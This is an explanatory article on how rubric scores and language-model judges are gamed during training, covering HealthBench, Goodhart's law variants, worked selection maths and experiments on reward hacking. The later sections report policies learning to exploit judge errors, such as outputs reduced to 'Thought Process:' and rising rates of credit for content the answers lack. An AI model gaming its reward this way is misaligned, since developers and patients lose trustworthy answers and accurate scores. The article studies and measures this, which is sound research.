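# How scoring rubrics for open-ended reasoning are gamed, and what narrow definitions of correctness cost

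## Rubrics, automated judges and questions without a single answer

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays. Developers of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, use them to evaluate models on questions that have no answer key and, more recently, to train models on such questions. A second language model usually does the scoring. A model's score can rise even when its answers get no better or get worse.

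### Three kinds of question

The sum 17 × 24 has one answer, 408, and a program can mark a reply by comparing two numbers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) credits training on such tasks with strong gains in mathematics and coding, where a known answer or a suite of software tests settles what is correct. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, points out that a right-or-wrong mark carries no information about the reasoning behind the answer, so a lucky guess gets the same mark as a sound derivation.

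Suppose a doctor writes that a patient with haemophilia, a disorder in which blood fails to clot, has a bleeding joint and falling blood pressure, and that clotting factor has not stopped the bleeding. Many good replies are possible, and they can differ in order, length and emphasis. A bad reply might consist almost entirely of true sentences but leave out the one that matters. This task is open-ended, meaning it has many acceptable answers of differing quality and no answer key. The quality of a reply still depends on medical facts, and it will later be known whether the patient recovered.

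Whether human beings have free will is a harder case, because no later event will settle it. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call such questions conceptual, meaning that they have no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for resolving them, but people can make progress on them by considering arguments. A question can be very hard without being conceptual. For example, a proof would settle whether there is a fast method for factoring large numbers. Many topics include both kinds of question. Voting theory includes the mathematical question of whether a given set of axioms is inconsistent and the conceptual question of what properties a voting rule ought to have.

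Cooper and colleagues argue that something can still be scored, because arguments are easier to assess than conclusions. Suppose someone objects that utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the most welfare, gives no clear guidance when amounts of welfare are infinite. If the defender has restricted the theory to finite cases, the objection is nearly irrelevant, and a reader can see this without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. Deciding how much such a score is worth when experts disagree is a separate problem from those that arise in medicine, where most experiments on rubrics have taken place.

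### HealthBench

The standard example of rubric scoring is HealthBench, a medical benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring procedure) that OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025). *Medmarks* (2026) adds that the physicians cover 26 specialties. Each conversation ends with a message from a user, who may be a patient or a health professional. The model under test writes the next reply, and a judge decides whether the reply meets each of the criteria for that conversation. A judge can be a person or a language model, and some papers call it a "verifier". HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, as its judge, and the median conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Chinese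 benchmark of similar design.

Every criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The haemophilia case above comes from HealthBench, and Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, show how four of its criteria apply to a reply from their own company's medical assistant:

- +10 for telling the user, within the first sentence or two, to call for emergency help;
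- −10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help;
- +7 for mentioning fluids to support the blood pressure;
- +8 for recommending clotting factor with a specific dose.

The reply recommended fluids and more clotting factor, but it gave no dose and never told the doctor to call anyone. It therefore scores 0, −10, +7 and 0 on the four criteria, a total of −3. HealthBench divides the total by the sum of the positive points, here 25, and sets any negative result to zero, so the reply scores zero on these criteria even though most of what it recommends is reasonable treatment. Two of the four criteria depend on whether the reply tells the doctor to call for help, which reflects a clinical judgement that calling for help comes first.

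Each criterion also belongs to one of five "axes": accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergency referrals, global health and responding under uncertainty. Liu and Liu found that 85% of the conversations are in English and that most are synthetic, not transcripts of real consultations. The mix of diseases reflects what people might type into a chatbot more than what doctors see in clinics.

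The main reason to use an automated judge is scale. Marking one model once on the full benchmark takes tens of thousands of verdicts, because each of the 5,000 conversations has its own list of criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) also note in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other, and that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases that more than one of them marked.

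### From criteria to a reward

To train a model on a rubric, a developer needs one number per answer. The model in training is the policy, and the number is its reward. Mahmoud and colleagues give the general formula. The judge decides whether each criterion holds, and then:

reward = (weights of the positive criteria met + absolute weights of the negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

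The score always lies between 0 and 1. An arithmetic problem with an answer key can be scored the same way, using a rubric with a single criterion, "matches the known answer".

Suppose a question about a medicine has three criteria: +5 for advising the user to see a doctor the same day, +3 for stating a dose, and −4 for making a false claim. The absolute weights add up to 12. An answer that gives the advice, states no dose and says nothing false earns 5 for the advice and 4 for avoiding a false claim, so it scores 9/12, or 0.75. If the same answer adds an invented dose, it gains 3 for stating a dose but loses the 4 for avoiding a false claim, so its score drops to 8/12, or 0.67.

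| Answer | Formula above | HealthBench's formula |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, no dose, nothing false | 4/12 = 0.33 | 0/8 = 0 |
| Advice, no dose, nothing false | 9/12 = 0.75 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Advice, invented dose | 8/12 = 0.67 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Advice, correct dose, nothing false | 12/12 = 1 | 8/8 = 1 |

The two formulas give different numbers but put the four answers in the same order, because for any one question the first score is the second stretched and shifted by fixed amounts. The exception is where HealthBench raises negative totals to zero. The haemophilia reply scores zero under HealthBench's formula and would score 7/35, or 0.20, under the other.

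In the example, the invented dose lowers the answer's score by one point, but only because someone set the penalty for falsehood at 4 and the credit for a dose at 3. With a penalty of 2, the same sentence would raise the score from 7/10 to 8/10, and with no criterion about falsehood, from 5/8 to 8/8. The penalty also works only if the judge recognises that the dose is false. A judge that mistakes it for a correct dose will award 12/12, the same score as the best answer in the table.

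### How a score trains a model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them, and the training program adjusts the policy's internal parameters to make the better-scoring answers more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. After enough rounds on different prompts, the policy's answers shift towards whatever the judge scores highly.

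"Better" here means better than the other answers in the group. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures the spread of the scores. If the four answers in the table formed one group, their average would be 0.69 under the first formula. The complete answer would get about +1.3, the truthful but incomplete one +0.3, the one with the invented dose −0.1, and the one with neither advice nor dose −1.5. HealthBench's formula would give the same four values, since the subtraction and division remove any fixed shift or stretch. These values are all the policy learns from the rubric. If the judge wrongly passes the invented dose, training will reinforce inventing doses just as it would reinforce giving correct ones.

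Rubrics were used mainly for measurement until *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used them directly as rewards. The team, at the data company Scale AI, collected about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 scientific ones. They had a language model, rather than physicians, draft the rubrics from reference answers. They asked it for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Its rubric gives 5 points for applying the standard formula, which yields 780 units, 5 for recommending about 150 units, and 4 for explaining that doctors correct only part of the deficit at first because overcorrection is risky. The model being trained, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini,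 a cheap OpenAI model, judged them.

Training with rubrics improved scores. In a version of the experiment that trained on part of HealthBench and tested on another 1,000 conversations, a policy rewarded with the judge's overall mark out of ten scored 23.9%. The score was 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer to compare against, and 35.9% with rubrics drafted from reference answers. The physicians' rubrics did about as well, at 34.8%. In the main experiments, the best rubric method beat the plain mark out of ten by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

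The 31% figure is less reliable than the multiple-choice gain. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% may reflect the policy adapting to that judge. The multiple-choice test avoids this problem because it has an answer key, but its gain came from the policy trained on science prompts and does not show that the medical policy improved.

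Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, trained models on 4,500 HealthBench conversations and kept 500 for testing. Ordinary rubric training raised the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from 8.5 to 42.0 on the held-out conversations, but the model fell from 55.3 to 48.2 on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. A version already tuned to follow instructions held steady on MedQA, and the team's own method, which shows the model some of the rubric early in training, raised both scores. The drop on MedQA doesn't prove that the answers to patients got worse, since the two tests require different things.

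### Reporting, choosing and training

The same score can serve three purposes, and its faults matter more for some than for others. When researchers publish a score to report how a model performs, a fault in the rubric makes the number wrong but doesn't change the model. The number can still mislead, because it depends on the counting rule. Zheng and colleagues tested eleven models on cases with 30 criteria each. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria, but it scored 32.9% under a rule that gives an answer no credit until it has met ten of the 30. Ten is roughly the number physicians met in their own written answers.

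A hospital that buys the top-ranked model, or a developer who keeps the best-scoring of several saved versions, tends to pick one whose errors the rubric happens to miss. The damage is limited because they can choose only among models that already exist.

Training has no such limit, because the score changes what the model writes. A single pass over 20,000 prompts, with 16 answers to each, produces 320,000 scored answers. At the 7.5 criteria per question that Gunjal and colleagues report, that requires about 2.4 million verdicts. If some kind of sentence reliably earns undeserved marks, the policy has many chances to produce it by accident, and each time it does, training makes that kind of sentence more likely.

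### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and reward hacking

Two older ideas about measurement apply here. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audits of British universities. The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion about social indicators, the statistics that governments use to judge their programmes, such as school test scores. He wrote in the 1970s that the more an indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor.

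Goodhart's law concerns a measure that stops being informative. Campbell's law, often treated as the same, adds that the thing measured gets worse. If Goodhart's law applied to rubrics, a rising score would no longer show whether answers are improving. Under Campbell's law, the effort to raise the score would also make the answers worse.

In machine learning, the score is called a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want, and gaming it is called reward hacking. Definitions of reward hacking vary. *RubricArmor* (2026), following Skalse and colleagues (2022), reserves the term for cases in which raising an imperfect proxy lowers the true objective. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a measurable definition, in which the policy learns what its training judge rewards, so that on unfamiliar prompts this judge rates it well above what a stronger judge from another model family does.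 The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge can also be wrong. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) identifies the rubric version by answers that satisfy the criteria but violate their spirit.

The strict definition excludes a policy whose score rises while its answers merely stop improving, a common result that harms developers who trust the score. A broader definition covers this case by counting as reward hacking any way of raising the rewarded score that does not improve, or that damages, the quality the score stands for. This definition does not require intent, so a policy that has learned to invent doses because its judge accepts them is hacking its reward, whether or not anything in the model represents the doses as false.

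## Why optimising a score separates it from quality

A score that tracks quality well across ordinary answers can track it badly among the highest-scoring ones. Selection and training favour those answers, so they depend on the score where it is often least reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation breaks the link between a measure and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can occur together.

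### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the score is quality plus random error, so choosing the highest-scoring answer selects for scoring errors in its favour as well as for quality. Suppose two answers explain a drug's side effects equally well, but the judge passes one and fails the other over a small difference in wording. The answer that passes ranks higher only by luck.

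The extremal variant arises when optimisation pushes answers outside the range where the link between score and quality was observed. A rubric might give a point for each condition that could explain a patient's symptoms. Ordinary answers name two to five conditions, and in that range the longer lists may well come from more thorough answers. A policy trained on this rubric can learn to name forty, leaving the patient unable to tell which is likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of artificial agents, compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation is strong enough.

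In the causal variant, the score is correlated with quality, but raising the score does not raise quality. The haemophilia rubric, for example, rewards stating a dose of clotting factor. Doctors who state a dose have usually calculated it for the patient, so a dose in their answers is a sign of care. Rewarding doses teaches a policy to state one, whether or not it has been calculated for the patient. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without improving what the students have learned.

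The adversarial variant involves another party with its own goals. Suppose a company knows that a medical rubric deducts 10 points for failing to direct a user to emergency help. It could instruct its model to open every reply with advice to call an ambulance, which would avoid the penalty in emergencies but give people with colds bad advice. Manheim and Garrabrant classify Campbell's law and the "cobra effect" as adversarial. The cobra effect is named after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

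A policy in training does not fit the adversarial variant well, because it may have no goal that conflicts with the developer's. The reward shapes its behaviour much as the bounty shaped that of the cobra breeders. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists rubric grading among the settings where models exploit a judge's blind spots or manipulate its verdicts.

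### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

In the regressional case, let score = quality + error, where the two are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances add, so the score has variance 2 and standard deviation √2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the best score among 100 answers averages √2 × 2.51, or 3.55.

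The score is the sum of quality and error, which have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winning answer has an expected quality of 1.77, compared with 2.51 if the answer were chosen on quality itself.

| Answers to choose from | Best score | Quality of the answer with that score | Best quality available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
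| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

In this model, the gap between score and quality widens with more options to choose from, but quality keeps rising. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law is too strong here, because the score remains a useful guide for choosing even as it predicts quality less accurately.

*Embedded Agency* treats this variant as the easiest to beat because Bayesian statistics provides a correction, which here means halving every score. Halving corrects the estimates of quality but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same answer wins and the loss from 2.51 to 1.77 remains. Reducing that loss requires smaller errors. Quality's share of a high score is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. Averaging four independent verdicts would cut the error variance to a quarter, raise quality's share to 80%, and raise the expected quality of the top-scoring answer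 out of 100 to 2.24. Averaging would not help with a judge that always accepts invented doses, because all four verdicts would contain the same mistake.

### Rare, large errors

Normal distributions make very large errors extremely rare, but a judge's errors may not follow one. Suppose a judge scores 99 out of 100 answers correctly and gives the other 10 undeserved points because it contains a certain phrase. The variance of this error is 0.99, almost the same as before, but the effect of selection is very different.

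Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 answers gives an expected quality of 1.39, which is better than with normal errors because most groups of ten contain no answer with the phrase. Expected quality falls to 1.09 with 100 answers and 0.83 with 200, because a larger group is more likely to contain an answer with the phrase, and such an answer outscores almost any answer without it. With 1,000 answers, expected quality rises to 1.50, because about ten contain the phrase and the highest-scoring of those is chosen.

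The recovery depends on the error being at most 10 points. A heavy-tailed distribution has no such limit, and the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that when the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is large, it is usually because one of them is extreme rather than because both are fairly large. If errors have heavier tails than quality, the very highest scores will mostly belong to answers with extreme errors.

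El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several cases in which the error is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. If the goal is confined between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the goal rises and then levels off, so further selection is useless but harmless, which they call weak Goodhart. If the error instead follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the goal rises and then drops back to the average of an unselected group. They call this harmful case strong Goodhart. When the goal has the heavier tail, selection keeps working, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes as benign.

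A score that correlates highly with the goal can still fail under strict selection if its errors are heavy-tailed. For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no smaller a fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and goal in the whole population. The limit is about the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. For normally distributed errors, their rough limit at a correlation of 0.99 works out at one in 50 billion, which allows far stricter selection.

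These theorems do not apply directly to rubrics, because a rubric score lies between 0 and 1, which limits its error. The example with the phrase shows that limited errors can still do harm if they are large compared with real differences in quality.

Such errors are also easy to miss. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst answer has the highest reward, but before training it is so rare that reward and acceptability correlate positively overall. A developer who compares a judge with physicians on ordinary answers could find good agreement but learn little about the answers that training will make common.

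### Qualities that a rubric omits

Even a judge that makes no errors can steer a policy wrongly if the rubric leaves something out. Economists had already studied this problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test.

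In their model, a worker divides time between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer cannot, and the two are equally tiring per hour. Any bonus for the measured task makes an hour on it worth more to the worker, so the worker spends every hour on it. With a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the employer asks. The model assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for a worker who does not mind an uncertain income.

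The result depends on the two tasks competing for attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a bonus is more worthwhile when effort on the measured task makes the other task easier. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-order thinking, rewarding test scores would encourage both.

Suppose a medical answer has a fixed length, so its parts compete for space. A share *a* goes to facts that the rubric lists, and the remaining share *b* goes to checking whether the advice suits the patient. Let quality be √a + √b, with a + b = 1. The square roots mean that each further sentence of either kind adds less than the one before.

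Quality is highest where a little more of either kind would add the same amount, which means 1/(2√a) = 1/(2√b). This happens at a = b = ½, where quality is 1.41. If the rubric gives credit only for *a*, the score is highest at a = 1, where quality is 1.

| Share on listed facts (the score) | Quality |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.26 |
| 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.80 | 1.34 |
| 0.90 | 1.26 |
| 0.99 | 1.09 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

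A policy that starts at 0.10 improves at first, because its answers contain too few of the listed facts. After 0.50, the same reward makes its answers worse, slowly to begin with. Quality falls by 0.07 between 0.50 and 0.80, then by 0.09 between 0.99 and 1 alone, as the policy removes the last remaining check on whether the advice suits the patient.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, the user cares about several attributes of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute further, spend the freed resources on a rewarded one, and raise its score.

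Under further conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually leaves the user worse off than at the start, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. The conditions are roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. Diminishing returns like those in the table contribute to this. In the table, quality cannot fall below 1 because √b cannot fall below zero. But a real answer can do worse than omit a check, for example by recommending a drug the patient is allergic to. How often real rubrics leave out such faults is an empirical question.

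### Rising and then falling quality in experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how optimising a score separates it from quality. They did this work at OpenAI before rubric rewards came into use. At the time, developers usually trained language models with a learned reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Having people judge enough answers to trace the effect would have cost too much, so the team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised a language model against the proxies.

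They used two methods of optimisation: reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. For both, the gold score rose and later fell while the policy continued to optimise the proxy score. They described the curves with two formulas, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it started:

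- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

α sets the initial gain and β sets the later loss. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller losses, and more training data also helped. A larger policy did not over-optimise more, though they compared only two policy sizes.

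Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because under that assumption quality always rises with the score. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. For example, a proxy that has learned to score longer answers higher may keep doing so after extra length stops helping. But the gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment does not measure any gap between that model's scores and what people want.

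*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a different pattern in a legal reasoning model trained on a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, this proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. The proxy was useless from the start, so there was no early gain in quality that could later be lost. Rubric rewards usually contain more information about quality, and researchers have since measured how far training scores diverge from independent judgements.

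### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the damage from a judge's mistakes comes from errors in scoring the best answers.

The argument starts from a common form of training that rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result of this training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With λ = 0.1, the multiplier for an answer that scores 0.9 is about 55 times the multiplier for one that scores 0.5. As training gets stronger (smaller λ), the result depends more on which answers score highest.

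Zhang and colleagues assume that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a faulty judge reshuffles the scores without changing their overall distribution. They derive a formula for the resulting quality, which the table applies to two faulty judges. One reverses the order of the worse half of the answers, the other reverses the better half, and each ranks the remaining half correctly.

| Penalty λ | Average score | Quality, worse half reversed | Quality, better half reversed |
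|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

A judge's mistakes about poor answers hardly matter once training is strong, but its mistakes about good answers make quality rise and then fall, in a pattern like the one Gao and colleagues observed. The score climbs in exactly the same way with either kind of mistake, so a developer watching only the score could not tell which kind the judge was making.

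In the model, answers of equal quality always get equal scores, so it doesn't cover a judge that favours one answer for its wording. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses a different argument to reach a related conclusion, that wrongly scored answers usually do no harm if their scores are below the policy's average at the start of training. This is because training does not generally make such answers more likely. The exception is an excellent answer with a wrongly low score, which the policy may then never learn to give.

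Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea with rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then compared pairs of strong answers and added criteria that told them apart. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for saying that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored answers with the rubrics during training, and GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of a stronger model, Qwen3-8B.

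On medical prompts, the untrained policy won 10.8% of these comparisons. Training with the initial rubrics raised this to 21.7%, and training with rubrics refined on four varied pairs of excellent answers raised it to 34.4%. The HealthBench score rose from 0.17 to 0.30 with the initial rubrics and to 0.35 with the refined ones. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Refining the rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

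The most direct support comes from comparing rubrics refined on one pair of good answers with rubrics refined on one pair of excellent answers. The good pair improved the rubric's accuracy more on weak answers, and the excellent pair improved it more on strong ones. Training with the excellent pair gave a higher win rate, 26.5% against 22.4%. But using more varied pairs of excellent answers raised the win rate from 31.4% to 34.4% even though accuracy on strong answers fell from 49.2% to 47.9%, so accuracy on strong answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

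Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to pick the winners, so that the rubric writer and the judge would not differ in their preferences. This choice makes the experiment a cleaner test of the theory but weaker evidence that physicians would prefer the new answers. The HealthBench scores are only a partial check, because GPT-4.1 usually judges those too.

### When a proxy stays useful

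Imperfect scores are often worth optimising. In the regressional example, choosing the best of 100 answers by a score that was half noise gave a quality of 1.77, compared with 0 for an answer picked at random. Gao and colleagues' gold score rose before it fell. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general result called Goldilocks' law. For any amount of information about the true goal, however small, some proxy containing that much improves on current performance if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough. In the same model, a sufficiently capable optimiser with a similarly crude proxy causes a catastrophe. The theorem guarantees that a safe level of capability exists but does not specify that level for a particular rubric.

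Random error in the score does little harm if it is small compared with real differences in quality and has thinner tails than the distribution of quality. Errors about poor answers are mostly tolerable if the judge ranks good answers correctly, including the new kinds of answers that training produces.

An omitted quality is safe if it improves along with the rewarded ones, as with Holmstrom and Milgrom's complementary tasks, or if the optimiser cannot change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the omitted attributes stay fixed, a suitably chosen proxy rises only if the user's benefit rises. Keeping those attributes fixed is hard when a policy writes whole answers, because almost any change to one part can affect another.

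A more practical condition is that the rubric rewards whatever currently matters most and that someone revises it before the policy moves far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation which wastes no resources then brings a gain, at least near the starting point. In the example with two kinds of content, rewarding listed facts is right while their share is below one half, and the developer should change the rubric at that point. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also implies that revision helps. If a developer splits training into *k* equal rounds and retrains the proxy between them, the final gold score should rise by βd log k. They derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

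Where revision is impossible, a developer can limit the optimisation. The standard tool is a penalty on KL divergence, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it only had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* finds that the penalty does not solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors either. Stopping early works if the developer knows when quality has peaked, but the training score cannot show this because it keeps rising. For medical answers, physicians can mark a sample at intervals during training. For a question such as whether people have free will, experts may disagree about which answers have improved.

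## Judges that credit what an answer does not contain

When a judge credits something that an answer does not contain, training reinforces the answer anyway. The harm depends less on how often the judge makes this mistake than on whether the policy can learn to write answers that trigger it.

### Which mistakes a policy can learn

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards, mainly in mathematics and code, where researchers can compare a reward with a known answer. Random errors mostly slowed learning. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards.

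Errors that depend on a feature of the answer can do much more damage. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model ended up solving 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The model did not exploit a similar error that occurred only half the time. The damage in these experiments grew with how much the feature raised an answer's expected reward and how often the model produced the feature before training.

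How often the untrained policy uses a phrase that earns undeserved points matters because Group Relative Policy Optimization compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose one of 16 otherwise equally good answers contains such a phrase. That answer gets a value of +3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26, however many points the phrase earned. If the untrained policy uses the phrase in one answer in 20, about 56% of groups of 16 will contain it. If it uses the phrase in one answer in 1,000, only 1.6% will, and the policy will learn nothing about the phrase from the other groups.

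Language-model judges tend to err towards accepting answers. Gupta and Joshi report that one model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some judges accept answers with no content. In one training run, 94% of a policy's outputs ended up being just the words "Thought Process:" because the judge tended to pass answers that began that way.

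A researcher with an answer key can spot that sort of failure at once. Rubric training has no answer key, so finding undeserved credit requires another standard of comparison.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues used stronger judges as that standard. They trained Qwen2.5-7B four times, twice on 12,519 medical prompts and twice on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own model-generated rubric, and every criterion had a positive weight. In each domain, one policy was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that is more accurate but costs much more to run. All other training settings were the same.

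The reference panel, which took no part in training, consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from three companies. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both domains. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors favoured the policy. It wrongly passed 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria, and wrongly failed 6.8% and 4.4% respectively.

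A larger share of the policy's credit was undeserved than these error rates suggest. The panel gave the untrained policy about a quarter of the available medical points. At that rate, GPT-4o-mini would correctly credit about 18 of every 100 medical criteria and wrongly credit about 10, so more than a third of its credits would be wrong before training began. By the same rough calculation, 18% of GPT-OSS-120B's credits would be wrong.

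To follow what happened next, Mahmoud and colleagues had each policy answer 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. At each of these checkpoints they calculated an exploitation rate:

1. Find the criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint.
2. Among these, find the criteria that all three panel members reject.
3. Divide the total weight of the rejected criteria by the total weight of all the newly credited ones.

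Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria, worth 5, 4, 3 and 3 points. All three panel judges accept the criterion worth 5 and reject the one worth 4 and one of those worth 3. They split two to one against the other. The rate is (4 + 3)/15, or 47%. A majority rule would also count the split verdict and give 67%, so requiring all three to reject makes the measure cautious. The measure covers only new credits, so it leaves out any credit the policy was already getting, rightly or wrongly, at the previous checkpoint.

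With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of medical training, the panel unanimously found that about two thirds of what the judge newly credited was missing from the policy's answers. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

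The weak judge is the more likely cause of the rising rate, though the rise alone does not prove that the policy was increasingly exploiting the judge's mistakes. The rate could also rise because, once a policy meets most of the easy criteria, more of its new credits come from borderline ones, where any judge is less accurate. But the policies trained with GPT-OSS-120B should also have reached that point, and their rate did not rise.

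Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, like the 7-billion version. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, so they gave better answers overall, but they still learned the judge's errors.

### What happened to the answers

GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising until the last or second-to-last checkpoint, while the panel's levelled off about halfway through training. As an outside check, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table gives all scores as percentages.

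| Training step | Panel's score (trained with GPT-4o-mini) | HealthBench (trained with GPT-4o-mini) | HealthBench (trained with GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 37.9 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

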